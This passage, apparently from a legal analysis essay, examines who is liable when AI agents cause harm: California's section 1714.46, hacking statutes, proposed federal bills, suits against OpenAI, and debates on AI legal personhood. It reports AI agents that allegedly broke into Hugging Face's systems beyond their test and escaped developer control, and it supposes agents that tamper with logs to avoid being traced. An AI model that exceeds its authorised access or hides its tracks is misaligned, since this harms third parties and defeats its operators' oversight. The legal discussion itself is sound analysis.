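Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46.

The same section preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of other people or entities. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version because they feared courts would read it as excluding such evidence. If the backup case happened in California, the statute would affect the company's possible arguments as follows.

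| What the company argues | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the files by itself | Barred |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the files | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would touch that folder | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer hid a known fault | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
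| The owner ignored advice to keep a second copy | Allowed, as evidence of the owner's fault |

A company barred from arguing that "the agent did this by itself" may still argue that "nobody could have predicted what the agent did". The two arguments are similar, and a clever lawyer will try to use the second to make the first. Judges will have to decide how much a defendant may say about a machine's independence when trying to prove that the harm was unforeseeable.

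The statute also helps victims less than one might expect from its subject. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, accepted that it would not make a case easier to prove. If the company took reasonable care, the owner's negligence claim still fails.

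### Why criminal law is harder

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and courts look for it in a human being, even when the defendant is a company. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. An engineer who starts a test of AI agents and expects them to stay inside it does not intend to access anyone else's computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that such hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents, as Cobun Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

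Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a way around the difficulty in *AI Gone Rogue*. Part of the Act covers people who cause damage recklessly, that is, by consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A prosecutor could argue that a company is reckless if it disables a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

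The weakness of this argument is that the offence requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite don't solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. He had not wanted to do damage, but he had built the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that went wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, had meant to keep its agents away from Hugging Face.

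Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. But an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Their firm advises companies to record each decision to relax a safeguard, the risks they considered, and who approved it, because such a record can be an effective answer to a charge of recklessness.

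In the backup case, a prosecutor would find no one at the company who meant to delete another firm's files. Ayres and Balkin favour a legal presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, which could supply the missing intention. That may be acceptable when the penalty is paying for lost data, but it is much harder to justify sending an engineer to prison for an intention that nobody had.

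US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a different solution, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Liability would fall on the operators and developers, not on the agents as the headline suggests.

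The descriptions of the bill are less clear about whose recklessness would count. MeriTalk's summary attributes recklessness to the agent, while Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". His version is easier to apply because a court can ask which risks a user knew about. If the agent itself had to be reckless, the court would need to decide whether software can consciously disregard a risk, which again raises the question of whether a note in a log amounts to knowledge.

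The bill's rule for developers could also make a crime out of what is now ordinary carelessness, because someone who merely had reason to know of a danger may never have thought about it. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies should face prison. Criminal law already punishes some carelessness, as in negligent homicide, but it usually requires a serious departure from normal care.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate proposal that stays within civil law, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

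### The cases against OpenAI

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and the chipmaker Nvidia then agreed to buy it. But on 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

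The suit shows that the section does little for a plaintiff on its own. Even if OpenAI cannot blame its agents, LASST must still prove that the company acted knowingly. The section also concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and LASST was not a victim of the attack. LASST argues that it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A court may find that harm too remote from the attack. LASST has asked for an injunction, a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but not for damages.

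California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people.

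The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK, in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI says that it takes the problem seriously and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

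The case will depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, what they told the public, and what they did about earlier warnings. Neither of the state's claims requires a judge to decide what the agents wanted. Bonta set aside what he called "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed the company's culture. Other states had already sued the company over ChatGPT, beginning with Florida in June.

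FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents act independently. At a conference in Texas on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", Reuters reports in *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He said that companies had described systems as breaking loose, but that records later showed that the systems were following instructions. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he compared an agent to a hammer and said that whoever swings it should suffer the consequences. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

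Comparing an agent to a hammer makes sense when a user orders it to hack a bank, but less so for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI told its agents to do well on a test and nobody is known to have told them to attack that company. The comparison also fits poorly because a hammer doesn't choose what to hit. Ferguson can hold OpenAI responsible without it, since a company can be careless with something that acts independently, just as an owner can be careless in fencing a bull.

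The hammer comparison could protect some developers. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that penalising a developer for what others might do with a general tool would discourage innovation. Similarly, a hammer's manufacturer usually isn't liable for damage done by the person who swings it. OpenAI was both the maker and the user in July, but in the backup case the maker and the user are different companies.

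### Should a machine be a legal person?

Some lawmakers have considered making the machine itself legally responsible. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several long-term options, including a special legal status that could make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament did not create this status, and it said that a human must be responsible for the time being.

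The law could treat a robot as a legal person even if it has no mind, as it already does with companies. A company can own a warehouse and owe damages for a fire there. A robot with the same status would need its own money, perhaps from an insurance fund that its manufacturer and owner paid into. The victim could then claim from the fund without working out whose mistake had caused the harm.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal to give robots legal personality. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that the comparison with companies failed because people direct a company. The proposal could also shield manufacturers from liability, which is at least as serious an objection. If a robot's fund holds £100,000 and the robot does £5 million of damage, making the robot the only defendant protects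 its manufacturer from most of the bill. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, warns against developments that might let those who profited from an AI avoid liability for what it does. By October 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea, and its recommendations on liability stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

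Several American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient", but whether a machine feels anything is a question of fact that, unlike its legal status, a legislature cannot decide.

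Later proposals have been more selective. Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a society could give machines only the useful parts of personhood. In the same year, Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars proposed that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. An agent that hacked a server would then break the law in the same sense that a person would, and developers would have to design agents to obey the law.

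The objection about money is much weaker against duties of this kind. A robot with its own fund replaces the company as the defendant, but an agent with duties and no property cannot pay anyone, so its wrong would matter mainly because somebody else was liable for it. Giving agents such duties would open the employer's route in Weil's analysis. A legislature could therefore use a limited legal status to increase a company's liability, provided it also decided what should happen when an agent abandons its assigned task, as the bouncer does when he attacks his rival.

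### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a "canine agentic framework" from three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. The framework sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. It is modelled on medieval English law, which distinguished ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves in a similar way. These categories were practical and implied no moral judgment of the animals.

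| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The Harvard group compares AI agents to animals, according to how risky they are and whether they have an owner. Low-risk agents with owners are like Pomeranians, and high-risk ones are like pit bulls. The owner pays for the harm either kind does, but the pit bulls also need closer regulation. Ownerless, low-risk agents are like foxes, which are largely tolerated, though a developer who deliberately releases a malicious model may still be liable. Ownerless, high-risk agents are like wolves, which medieval England exterminated. The group doesn't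 necessarily want to do the same to these agents, but it does want to keep them away from anything dangerous. It proposes digital "dog tags" that would record each agent's owner, permissions and abilities.

The attack on Hugging Face, which the article treats as a version of the wolf scenario, fits the pit bull scenario better because the agents had an owner, and OpenAI identified itself within days of Hugging Face's announcement. Until then, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, which was the more difficult problem. A tag would have helped if it had stayed on, but agents that tampered with logs might also have removed it, so the infrastructure would have to check for tags before granting access instead of trusting agents to keep them.

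The Harvard wolves, unlike Weil's tiger, have no keeper to pay for the harm they do. Weinstock suggests treating an agent without a keeper somewhat like a corporation, with insurance pools or government funds to compensate its victims. This is the strongest practical case for giving a machine some legal status, because there may be no human defendant whom that status would shield. But this treatment should apply only after a real search for an owner, or developers would gain by making their agents hard to trace.

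In the backup case, the agent is probably comparable to a pit bull. It is risky because it can delete other firms' data, and its log and the access it received connect it directly to the company.

### Liability without moral agency

All the existing routes to compensation work whether or not a machine is a moral agent, just as a tiger's keeper must pay for the harm it does even though nobody thinks the tiger did wrong. Negligence requires a careless person or company, product liability requires a defect, and strict liability requires only a certain kind of danger. A hacking prosecution does require a state of mind, but in a human defendant rather than the machine.

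A machine's legal status is also a poor guide to its moral status. A newborn baby is a legal person who can inherit a house, but she cannot do wrong. If an AI system ever became a moral agent, Idaho could still deny it legal personhood, but that would not show that the system was blameless. Similarly, a court order requiring OpenAI to pay damages would not be a finding that its AI agents were mere tools.

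Moral agency could matter to a court on one issue, causation. If the agent in version C turned out to be a responsible agent, a company outside California might argue that the agent's choice had broken the chain of causation, as a stranger's deliberate act can. In California, section 1714.46 would block that argument, because its bar on blaming an autonomous machine has no exception for one that is morally responsible.
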